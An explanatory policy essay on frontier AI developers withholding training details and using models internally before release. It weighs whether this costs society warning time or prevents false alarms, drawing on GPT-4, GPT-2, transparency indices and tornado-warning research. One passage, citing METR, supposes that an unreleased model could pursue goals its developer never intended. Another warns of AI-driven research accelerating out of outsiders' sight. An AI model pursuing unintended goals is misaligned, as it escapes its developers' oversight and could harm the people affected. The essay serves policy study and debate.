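# Secrecy about frontier AI training and society's warning time

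## What AI developers keep private and what warning time means

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them, and most people use them as chatbots or coding assistants. Developers used to publish the main facts about how they trained these models, including their size and the amount of data and computing used, but most have stopped. They also use new models internally before anyone outside the company can try them. As a result, the governments, schools, banks and others that have to adjust to a new model often learn what it can do on the day it comes out. People disagree about how much this matters and whether earlier notice would help anyone or only spread alarm.

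### How developers train a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training means adjusting those numbers. Training compute, also called training scale, is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For large models, the total has 24 digits or more. According to *Data on AI Models*, by the research group Epoch AI, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more money.

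The first stage is pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, has it guess each next token (a word or a piece of one), and nudges the parameters towards the right answer. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model still guesses on text it has not seen. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

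A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Loss, also called log-perplexity, falls fairly regularly as training compute grows, and researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to that relation.

In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards good results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes a version in which people judged the model's outputs and the training made the preferred kind more likely. Developers now also reward models for solving problems in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning can change a model a great deal while its pretraining loss stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal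 pretraining losses. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave much less detail. In it, OpenAI said that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it had been pretrained on public and licensed data, then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld any further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

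OpenAI gave two reasons, competition and safety, but did not say which of them covered training compute. The competitive reason is easy to reconstruct, since a rival who knows the model's size, data and compute knows what to copy and roughly how much to spend. The safety reason could be to keep training details from careless developers or to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI was worried enough about a race to ask forecasters how publicity around the release might affect it. It also promised to share more details with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

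A chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report plots the loss of GPT-4 and several smaller models against training compute, scaled so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Readers can see what fraction of GPT-4's compute each smaller model used, but not the absolute amount for any of them.

### Disclosure in 2026

Since 2023, a group of university researchers, most of them at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, has graded AI developers on 100 indicators of what they make public, each worth one point. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. Their average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. I would not treat the drop from 2024 as strong evidence that companies became less open, because the team changed the test between the two editions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged.

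The drop in cooperation is easier to interpret. According to the summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

The scores on computing are the most directly relevant to training scale. They cover nine indicators, including the compute of the final training run, the hardware and the energy use. Companies earned 26% of these points on average. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, earned all of them and were the only two to disclose the compute of the final run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek got 44% and Meta 22%. Google and Elon Musk's xAI each got one of the nine points, and OpenAI and Anthropic got none. Wan and colleagues point out that disclosure was poorest for the models that outsiders believe took the most compute. Disclosure has also declined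 in some cases. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its flagship model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

Those grades concern the companies' flagship models of May 2025. A later survey, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), has similar findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code. Developers of recent American models did not directly report training compute either, so the survey relies on Epoch AI's estimates.

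In November 2026 OpenAI became somewhat more open when its chief scientist published the company's internal measurements of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, explains that the measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and later models got below 0.8. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) welcomed the release as "rare transparency". Anthropic has also shared measurements of its own.

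The competitive worry of 2023 remained. Pachocki concedes that the figures give rivals a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but argues that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. The figures are for loss, which measures how well pretraining turned out, not how much compute it used, and leaves out whatever reinforcement learning added afterwards.

### From cluster to release

Before a training run can start, someone has to build a cluster, the large group of linked chips that will do the training, and supply it with power. The run then takes months. Stanford HAI reports that leading models have trained for more than 100 days, and Epoch AI estimates that training time at the frontier has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This growth should end soon, because runs of more than about nine months probably make no economic sense.

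The developer has some information about a model's performance while it is still training. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It also built automatic tests to compare intermediate versions of a model during training.

Once training finishes, the developer can examine the model properly, although it is still rough. Further reinforcement learning, safety testing and product work follow. Internal deployment, meaning the developer's use of the model inside the company, can begin during this period. In a passage that Wan and colleagues quote, Google says it may test a model inside the company first, then release it to trusted outside testers, then to a small portion of users, and then more widely. Only seven of the 13 companies in the index disclosed their release stages. The interval before release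 is often substantial. When Epoch AI estimated the spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, it allowed for a lag of several months between the computing used for a model and its public release.

Arguments about "transparency" tend to run together several things that an outsider might learn along the way:

- That a training run exists. The developer knows this before the run starts. It tells others that a new model may be coming, and almost nothing about what the model will do.
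- The scale of the run. The developer plans this in advance and knows it exactly at the end. Its value as a warning depends on how well scale predicts capability.
- What the model can do. The developer can forecast some of this early and measure it after training, then has to measure again as reinforcement learning changes the model.
- When the public will get access. This is a business decision, which the company may take late and can change.

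Each is useful to different people. Someone who defends a bank's computers needs to know whether a model can find flaws in software, and can't work out which flaws to fix from a FLOP count. A head teacher who knows what a model can do still needs to know when it will be released. Developers can disclose one item without the others, and can even release a model before they publish information about its capabilities. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, according to *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer.

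### Warning time as a difference between dates

Let K be the date when the people who must respond to an AI capability learn of it, and E the date when its effects reach them. Warning time is E − K. Response time, R, is how long they need to prepare, which varies greatly between institutions. They will be ready in time if they start preparing as soon as they learn of the capability and E − K is at least R.

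Lost warning time is the extra warning that disclosure would have given. If disclosure had moved the date of learning from K to an earlier date K′ and changed nothing else, the loss would be K − K′. But if the announcement had also made competitors hurry, so that the effects arrived at an earlier date E′, the loss would be (E′ − K′) − (E − K), which is smaller and could be negative.

GPT-4 is a convenient example because OpenAI published the dates. According to OpenAI, the model finished training in August 2022. That same month, the company began recruiting outside experts to test it, and it eventually engaged more than 50. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023 and said in the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted that day, that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" it. OpenAI did not name a day in August, so the gap between the end of training and release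 was between six and a half and seven and a half months. During that time, OpenAI could have told the public what it was already letting a few dozen testers see.

In the autumn of 2022, after pretraining GPT-4, OpenAI could likely have announced a fair part of what it later reported, though the finished product did not exist yet. The exam results, which were the easiest part of the eventual announcement for a layperson to grasp, probably did not depend much on the later work. OpenAI found that the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a model such as o3, which owes so much to reinforcement learning, an announcement at the end of pretraining would have missed much of what was new.

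The exam results also illustrate a jump at release, the gain that the public sees between one release and the next. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 scored around the top tenth. Outsiders saw that change all at once, even if it had come about gradually inside the company. Smooth progress with long silences between releases is enough to produce such a jump. A jump against trend, by contrast, is a gain larger than the earlier trend predicted, and researchers express it in months ahead of that trend.

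Losing seven months of warning matters only if someone could have used them. Suppose, with invented figures, that people get seven months of warning with disclosure and none without it. A school that needs four months to redesign its exams would have enough time. A regulator that needs two years to write a rule would get less than a third of the way, which helps only if a partly written rule is worth having. A company that already had all the time it needed would gain nothing, and neither would a ministry that read the notice but still waited for the release. In general, if R is the time someone needs to prepare, the preparation time gained from disclosure is at most the smaller of R and the warning time with disclosure, minus the smaller of R and the warning time without it. The gain could be less if people doubt the notice or don't act on it the day they get it.

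Some argue that secrecy about training and internal deployment lets large gains in capability arrive without warning, which leaves governments and the public less time to prepare and makes them more likely to overreact. Others argue that this secrecy spares society premature alarm and hype.

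## The case that secrecy costs society time to prepare

Some people who disagree about much else in AI policy share a worry about secrecy. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took different views of a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. A few weeks later they published a joint proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They argued that a democracy can't deliberate about AI when the public, and even many experts, have no idea what companies are building.

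Their argument, and that of others who share the worry, rests on four premises:

1. Large gains in capability happen in private. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the company announces it.
2. Outsiders learn of the gain at release. As recently as early 2024, according to Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, governments first heard of a powerful new model from "the corporate blog post".
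3. Institutions need months or years to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, gives examples such as training the operators of critical infrastructure to resist AI-driven attacks and building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly.
4. People who respond late do too little or too much. Ball and Kokotajlo fear that a misinformed public could pass "clueless laws", or take no action where some was merited.

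If all four are true, companies that reported their gains earlier would give everyone else more time, and governments would probably respond more sensibly.

There is good evidence that AI companies make gains in private. Besides GPT-4, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's Voice Engine, which the company finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024. It also cites an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The gap can be shorter. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

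Governments rely less than they used to on release announcements to learn what AI can do. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for reports on the risks of internal use. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about internal models or make public. A regulator may now learn of a gain in capability before a model is released, while schools and banks still don't.

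There is less evidence on response times. Toner does not estimate how long any of the listed preparations would take. Retraining an industry probably takes longer than six weeks, but without figures nobody can tell whether a few extra months would be enough.

The claim about late responses is the weakest. Belfield writes that ignorance could have led to "overreaction and miscalibrated clampdowns", which is a possibility rather than an actual case. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya, makes a comparison with nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, regulations became so strict that construction of new American plants stalled until 2013. But everybody already knew the reactors existed, and the accidents caused the backlash. The comparison therefore shows that frightened governments regulate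 harshly, but not that earlier notice of a technology would calm them. The claim is also hard to refute, because "too little" and "too much" together cover nearly everything a government might do. To test it, someone would have to say beforehand what the right response was.

### What Belfield would have companies share

Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, started from a promise that companies had already made. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI developers agreed to assess the risks of their models before and during training. They also agreed to be open about how they did this, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In January 2025 Belfield set out what they could share before a training run begins. The main items are:

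- the expected start and end dates of training
- the expected compute in FLOP
- the expected capability of the model, including whether it will come near any risk threshold

He also lists the general nature of the training data, the cluster's location and power source, the security measures, and who will test the model and for how long.

These items are more useful together. Scaling laws relate a run's compute and data to its likely result, so an official could check whether a company's forecast of modest capability fits the size of the run. If it didn't, the official would have reason to question the company.

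Belfield thinks a wide range of institutions could use information about frontier training. Government testing institutes could keep staff free for the date training ends. Cybersecurity agencies and police could plan for criminal use of the model. Schools, universities, job centres and retraining providers could also start to prepare, but only if the information were public. Belfield would share other details, such as the exact security arrangements, only with trusted parties like the company's home government.

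Assuming GPT-4's training run took 100 days, notice at the start would have reached the public roughly ten months before the model did, while notice at the end would have come about seven months before. The earlier notice would have been a forecast, though, and Belfield acknowledges that perfect prediction is impossible and that a model can surprise its makers during training. This is one reason he wants companies to explain how they will monitor the run. His list also includes the end of training, but not a release date.

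Ball and Kokotajlo would accept less notice in exchange for more reliable information. Under their Foundation for American Innovation proposal, a company would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and a government institute could publish the news without naming the company.

Companies have reasons to resist disclosure. Belfield thinks the paperwork would be a small burden, since a company planning a training run already has the information. Commercial sensitivity is a more serious problem, because dates and compute give rivals clues about costs and release plans, and a rival might bring its own release forward. Belfield says someone has to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits, but he does not do so himself.

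Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. In the AI Futures Project essay, he says he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone. But Charnock and colleagues still see a risk that competitors who learn of a big shift towards internal use will feel compelled to speed up their own.

### Gains that leave no outward sign

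A delay of a few months matters more if a great deal can happen in those months. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes one way it could. Inference is the computing a model uses to answer a question, and a model that works longer often gives a better answer. A company could use this in training by having its current model produce slow, careful answers, training a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeating the process with the new model.

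DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. Ord thought it "not at all clear" that the method would work for language models.

If it did work, a company could make its best model far more capable without anyone outside knowing. Ord is especially interested in the political effect. The public and policymakers could not try the model, so it would not shift the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable. Governments would regulate less, and the shock would be more abrupt when the company released the model. This is compatible with Belfield's fear of overreaction, because a government could do too little before it learns of the model and too much afterward.

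Ord's reasoning also implies that figures alone might achieve little, because in his account people become open to new policies by trying new models, and they cannot try a FLOP count. He recommends policies that require companies to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans. That would help officials but might not move voters. The AI Futures Project essay suggests that companies give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, which is closer to the mechanism Ord describes.

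Stix and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Apollo Research, are concerned with companies that use AI to do AI research. Each system would help to build its successor, and the company would then put the successor to work on the next one. They illustrate the effect with algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how much less computing it takes to reach the same performance as methods improve. They take the current improvement to be threefold a year and suppose that AI researchers raise it to ninefold. The time t, in years, that the company now needs for what used to be a year's progress is given by

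9ᵗ = 3, so t = ½

A year's progress, a threefold improvement, takes six months. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it doubles the exponential growth rate, because two threefold improvements fit into one year, for a ninefold improvement in total. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, with each threefold improvement taking four months.

Outsiders could easily miss a rapid cycle of AI improving AI because the gains come from software. A company that wants ten times as much computing has to buy chips and find power for them, which people notice, but better algorithms run on the chips it already has. Stix and colleagues therefore warn that such an "intelligence explosion" might show no visible signs outside the company. Society would have very little time to react once it found out.

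The scenario might still leave traces, because automated researchers need computing power, and a company that gives them more has less for its customers. Charnock and colleagues would like companies to report what share of their inference goes to internal models, which would expose such a shift. Without such reports, outsiders could see a data centre but not how the company was using it.

Stix and colleagues also concede that AI progress over the last decade has been publicly visible and fairly predictable, which allowed some preparation. If that is right, their argument gives little reason to blame secrecy for earlier shocks. It is mostly a warning about what happens once AI does much of the research.

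### How steady progress looks sudden from outside

The jump in capability at each release is roughly the monthly gain multiplied by the number of months between releases. In an example with invented numbers, a company's best model gains 2 points a month on a capability test. The company releases a model every six months, and each model is three months old when it comes out. Then the monthly gain triples to 6 points, while the release schedule stays the same.

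| Invented example | Before the speed-up | After the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per month inside the company | 2 points | 6 points |
| Jump at each release | 12 points | 36 points |
| Company's lead over the public on release day | 6 points | 18 points |
| Company's lead just before the next release | 18 points | 54 points |

Employees see 6 points of progress every month. The public, used to releases that improve by 12 points, gets one that improves by 36. The public also learns of the speed-up late. If it begins just after the company has finished a model, the first release to show it comes nine months later. By then the company has gained 54 points, of which the public sees 36.

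At the old pace, those 36 points would have taken 18 months. The company gained them in six, so the release is also 12 months ahead of trend. Faster progress caused that gap, not secrecy. But the company's silence kept outsiders from noticing the speedup for nine months, which they could have used to prepare.

More frequent reports would help even if releases stayed as rare as before. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises a suggestion by Ajeya Cotra of METR that companies publish their highest internal test scores on fixed dates, for example every three months. In the invented example, this would halve the steps to 18 points, and outsiders would see signs of the speed-up within about three months. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose a report every 90 days or after each major internal update, whichever comes first. They acknowledge that some of the relevant tests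 are hard to run reliably, and that the best models may be close to the maximum score on them.

The tripled jump also depends on the company keeping to its six-month schedule. If competition forced it to release a model every two months, each jump would go back to 12 points.

### Whether companies will hold models back

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Seventeen expected that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

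Twenty interviewees also gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a more qualified answer, such as that it would vary by company. "Internal" generally meant withheld from the public, though not necessarily from the government.

Interviewees who expected secrecy mostly cited competition, since a company that sells a research tool also equips its rivals. Competition came up in 12 interviews and the shortage of computing in ten. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, which would make serving customers a poor use of it. As reasons to expect release, interviewees mentioned financial pressure in ten interviews and possible government intervention to stop companies from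 keeping such models to themselves in seven. Companies have to show investors growing revenue, and as the founder of a startup put it, "Holding a model back is expensive".

One interviewee described a middle course, in which a company keeps its largest model and uses it to train cheaper ones for sale. The public would then learn little from frequent releases about what the company had internally. Cotra similarly worries that a company far ahead of its rivals could release products only slightly better than theirs and keep its real lead secret.

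The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom about one in seven agreed, and found several through publications on self-improving AI or recommendations from other interviewees. People who have thought a lot about secret progress may be more inclined to expect it. Still, the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it came up in 17 interviews, and almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency.

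### Using the private period to prepare

One objection is that keeping a dangerous model private gives society warning time. If a company holds the model back for six months, criminals can't use it during that time, the company can test it and make it safer, and the rest of the world can get ready. On this view, a company that hurried to release its models would leave society worse prepared.

Toner's name for this kind of period is an adaptation buffer: people can already see which dangerous uses of AI are coming and still have some time to get ready. Toner's buffer runs from when the best models gain a capability until cheaper models with the same capability are widely available. The AI Frontiers essay applies the idea to the months between a model's first internal use and its release. Cybersecurity firms could use the newest models to find and fix software flaws before attackers could exploit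 them with public models.

Holding a model back gives defenders time to prepare only if they know about it. If they first learn of the model on the day of release, the delay postpones their warning by as much as it postpones the model's effects. A hospital that first hears of a model when it is released after a six-month delay has no more warning than if the company had released it at once. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Delay alone limits the spread for a while, but society adapts only if someone uses that time to build defences.

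Delaney and Acharya want AI companies to give cyber defenders access to unreleased models, perhaps with the government's help, and they say policymakers are "flying blind". Their longer report, *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, recommends that the US government use expanded evaluations to learn more about the systems companies have internally.

Advance warning helps only if defenders can act on it. A security firm needs access to the model, or at least a list of the flaws the model has found, and then enough time to write fixes and get customers to install them. Toner warns that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, especially if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together.

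METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes several ways a model could cause harm before its release: a thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that its developer never intended. A rival developer might also reach the same capability and release it first. In any of these cases, the effects could arrive while the company was still keeping its model secret.

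How widely a company should share news depends on who has to act on it. A software maker can fix a flaw for all its users, so a confidential warning to a few firms might protect many people, and publicity could help attackers. METR accepts that disclosure need not be immediate and compares it with the way security researchers handle newly discovered flaws. But a confidential briefing doesn't help schools or job centres that aren't included in it. Cotra doubts that it would work well even for governments, because a small agency without enough technical staff would struggle to interpret the evidence quickly or give a credible warning. She asks people to imagine how hard it would have been to contain COVID-19 if only governments had had the key data.

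Toner's longer buffer also suggests that secrecy does the most harm where a model's effects begin at release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company keeps a model private for six months and that criminals can't get a cheap equivalent until a year after its release. Defenders who first hear of the model at release still have 12 of the 18 months they could have had to prepare. A teacher whose pupils start using it on release day loses all six months of possible warning.

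## The case that secrecy prevents false alarm and hype

When a company announces a training run, its rivals hear the news on the same day as the schools and banks that have to prepare. The news may also be misleading, because nobody knows for certain what a model will do until it exists. So someone can agree that warning time is valuable and still want companies to keep quiet, for any of three reasons:

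- News of a large run or a strong new model makes rivals hurry, which brings the effects forward and tempts everyone to skimp on safety.
- The run may disappoint. Anyone who prepared for it has then wasted the effort, and a government may have restricted something harmless.
- If that happens often, people stop listening and ignore the warning that matters.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited the effect on rivals as a reason for their own caution. In 2019, many academic researchers complained that OpenAI and the press were making too much of a model called GPT-2. The idea that false alarms reduce trust comes largely from research on disasters, and applying it to AI relies on an analogy.

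Together, these reasons support secrecy about any training run, because news of the run spurs rivals if the model is impressive and is a false alarm if the model disappoints.

### News that makes rivals hurry

In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI described "acceleration risk", its fear that a race between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. This was one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch. OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their track record in forecasting competitions, to predict how changes to the launch's timing, publicity and commercialisation would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted less acceleration if OpenAI waited a further six months, and less if it publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had publicised GPT-3.

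This is fairly direct evidence for the view, since forecasters with a good record answered a specific question about a real launch. But the system card doesn't give the size of the predicted effects or the signs the forecasters had in mind, and OpenAI called its approach experimental. OpenAI released the model without the further delay, so nobody can check that forecast against events.

OpenAI itself cautioned, based on recent launches, that quiet communications may do little to slow a race, particularly when a model offers something new that people can easily try. It didn't name the launches, but one was probably ChatGPT, which became famous after a low-key release in November 2022.

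The forecasters judged timing and publicity, but OpenAI did not report asking them whether it should publish GPT-4's training compute. These are separate decisions, because a company can publish a compute figure in a technical appendix without telling journalists, or promote a model heavily without disclosing the figure. OpenAI also studied GPT-4's likely effect on other countries and concluded that the effect would come mostly from increased demand there for competing products. That demand comes from people who have seen what a model can do, and few of them would care how much compute was used to train it.

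A better argument for secrecy applies to compute figures, which are more useful to a rival planning its budget than to a school or a bank. Publishing them might do more to speed up the AI race than to help the public. This argument fails if rivals already have good estimates. It also gives a company no reason to hide the figures from a government that can keep them secret.

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful even about demonstrating what its best models could do.

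According to one employee, Anthropic had a model as good as ChatGPT six months before ChatGPT came out, so holding it back also deprived the public of six months of possible notice. It is hard to tell what this restraint achieved. It may have postponed a race, but it could not stop OpenAI from starting one. In a discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that Claude still seemed to be ahead of public models when Anthropic released it. The reader feared that the race between OpenAI and Anthropic was adding to both hype and progress.

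Anthropic did not keep Claude private in order to keep the public calm. In the same essay, Anthropic wrote that its job will be to sound the alarm if safe AI proves nearly impossible, and that people tend to be bad at recognising exponential growth in its early phases. If so, a company that hides its latest model makes that growth harder to see.

Racing reduces the benefit of early notice but does not necessarily cancel it. For example, if disclosure gave people ten months' warning and racing among rivals shortened that by three, seven months would remain. OpenAI's worry about safety standards is harder to offset, because seven months of preparation may not make up for poor testing by the model's developer.

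### Runs that disappoint

Belfield would have companies announce a training run before it starts, when they can only forecast the model's capability. Some of those forecasts will be too high. In its system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) described the model as its largest yet but reported no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. If OpenAI had announced the run in advance as its largest, a government that treated size as a sign of danger would have prepared for a risk that did not appear.

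How much harm this does depends on what the government does in response. Let p be the probability that the capability arrives, C the cost of preparing and L the loss that preparation would prevent. Preparing is worthwhile on average if

p × L > C

If a bank can spend £1 million to avoid a loss of £10 million, it should prepare whenever an alarm has more than a 10% chance of being right, even though up to nine in ten such alarms would be false. The threshold is higher when the response does more harm. A ban on a useful kind of research might do nearly as much harm as it prevents, so a government that imposed one on a 10% chance of danger would usually be making a mistake.

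This supports making cheap preparations early and expensive ones later, when the forecast is firmer. It supports secrecy only if governments can't make that distinction, or if a frightened public won't let them. A company that announced a training run could also publish a correction when the model fell short, which should limit the damage if people notice the correction.

### The alarm over GPT-2

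OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019 was something close to an experiment on public warning. *Better language models and their implications* introduced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a page or more of coherent text. The company warned that people might use such systems to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake posts and automate spam. It therefore released only a much smaller version and a technical paper, and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code.

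OpenAI's tone was more cautious than the reaction suggests. It said that it was not sure the decision was right, and that some researchers could reproduce the model. It also listed the model's weaknesses, such as a tendency to describe fires burning under water. On familiar topics, about half the samples were reasonable.

The press coverage was more excited, as in VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that laypeople were stunned and amazed, while academics who worked on language mostly responded negatively. The academics argued that the model was nothing special and that journalists shouldn't cover it, and they suspected OpenAI of keeping it secret to generate hype. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, thought they had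 missed the point. In Howard's view, GPT-2 was largely a bigger version of an earlier model, but people had ignored warnings about this kind of technology until OpenAI showed them what it could do.

Howard also thought that showing something is possible is perhaps the most important step in developing a technology, which suggests that news alone can help rivals. OpenAI had published the model's size but, as far as Howard could see, not the scale of its training, so Howard estimated it. The previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics chips, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so it might need 80 chips for a month. Renting them would have cost about $50,000 at the time, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. Howard expected another organisation to copy the model in a couple of months at the earliest.

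By August 2019, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. This fits the fear that news of a model spurs rivals to build their own, but OpenAI had also published a paper on the method, and others might have built larger models without any announcement. The publicity also spread caution, as the AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases for their own models.

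From May 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each with a larger version, and shared the biggest versions with selected research partners first. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that a model flexible enough to help with prose, poetry and programming is also flexible enough to misuse. OpenAI said the stages gave people time to study each version and discuss its consequences. In June the company testified in Congress about synthetic media, including machine-written text.

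OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, nine months after the warning. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, working with OpenAI, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, but OpenAI did not report any extremist group doing so.

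People found GPT-2's text fairly convincing. In one test by researchers at Cornell University, 72% of a group judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest version scored 6.72. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

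OpenAI was right that the model could produce persuasive fakes, but there was little sign in the first nine months that anyone used it that way. A sceptic can fairly call this a false alarm. However, the full model was not publicly available during those months, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. If misuse had to wait for more reliable models, as OpenAI thought likely, then the warning was early rather than false.

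GPT-2 does not clearly support either side, because OpenAI described what the model could do but delayed releasing it in full. The company's prominent warning caused some excitement and a quarrel among researchers, but governments did not obviously overreact. The delay gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text, though they made limited progress. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

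### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

One loud warning about one model can't show what repeated warnings would do. Weather forecasting offers better data, because American forecasters issue tornado warnings all the time and most of them come to nothing. Forecasters use two measures:

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)

probability of detection = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

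Lim, Liu and Egnoto report in *Cry Wolf Effect* that about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and that forecasters give warning of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes. A company that never announces anything raises no false alarms, but it also gives no warning of real dangers.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found evidence for a "cry wolf" effect. It compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The natural explanation is that people in areas with higher ratios had learned to ignore warnings, although casualty figures don't show how people responded to them.

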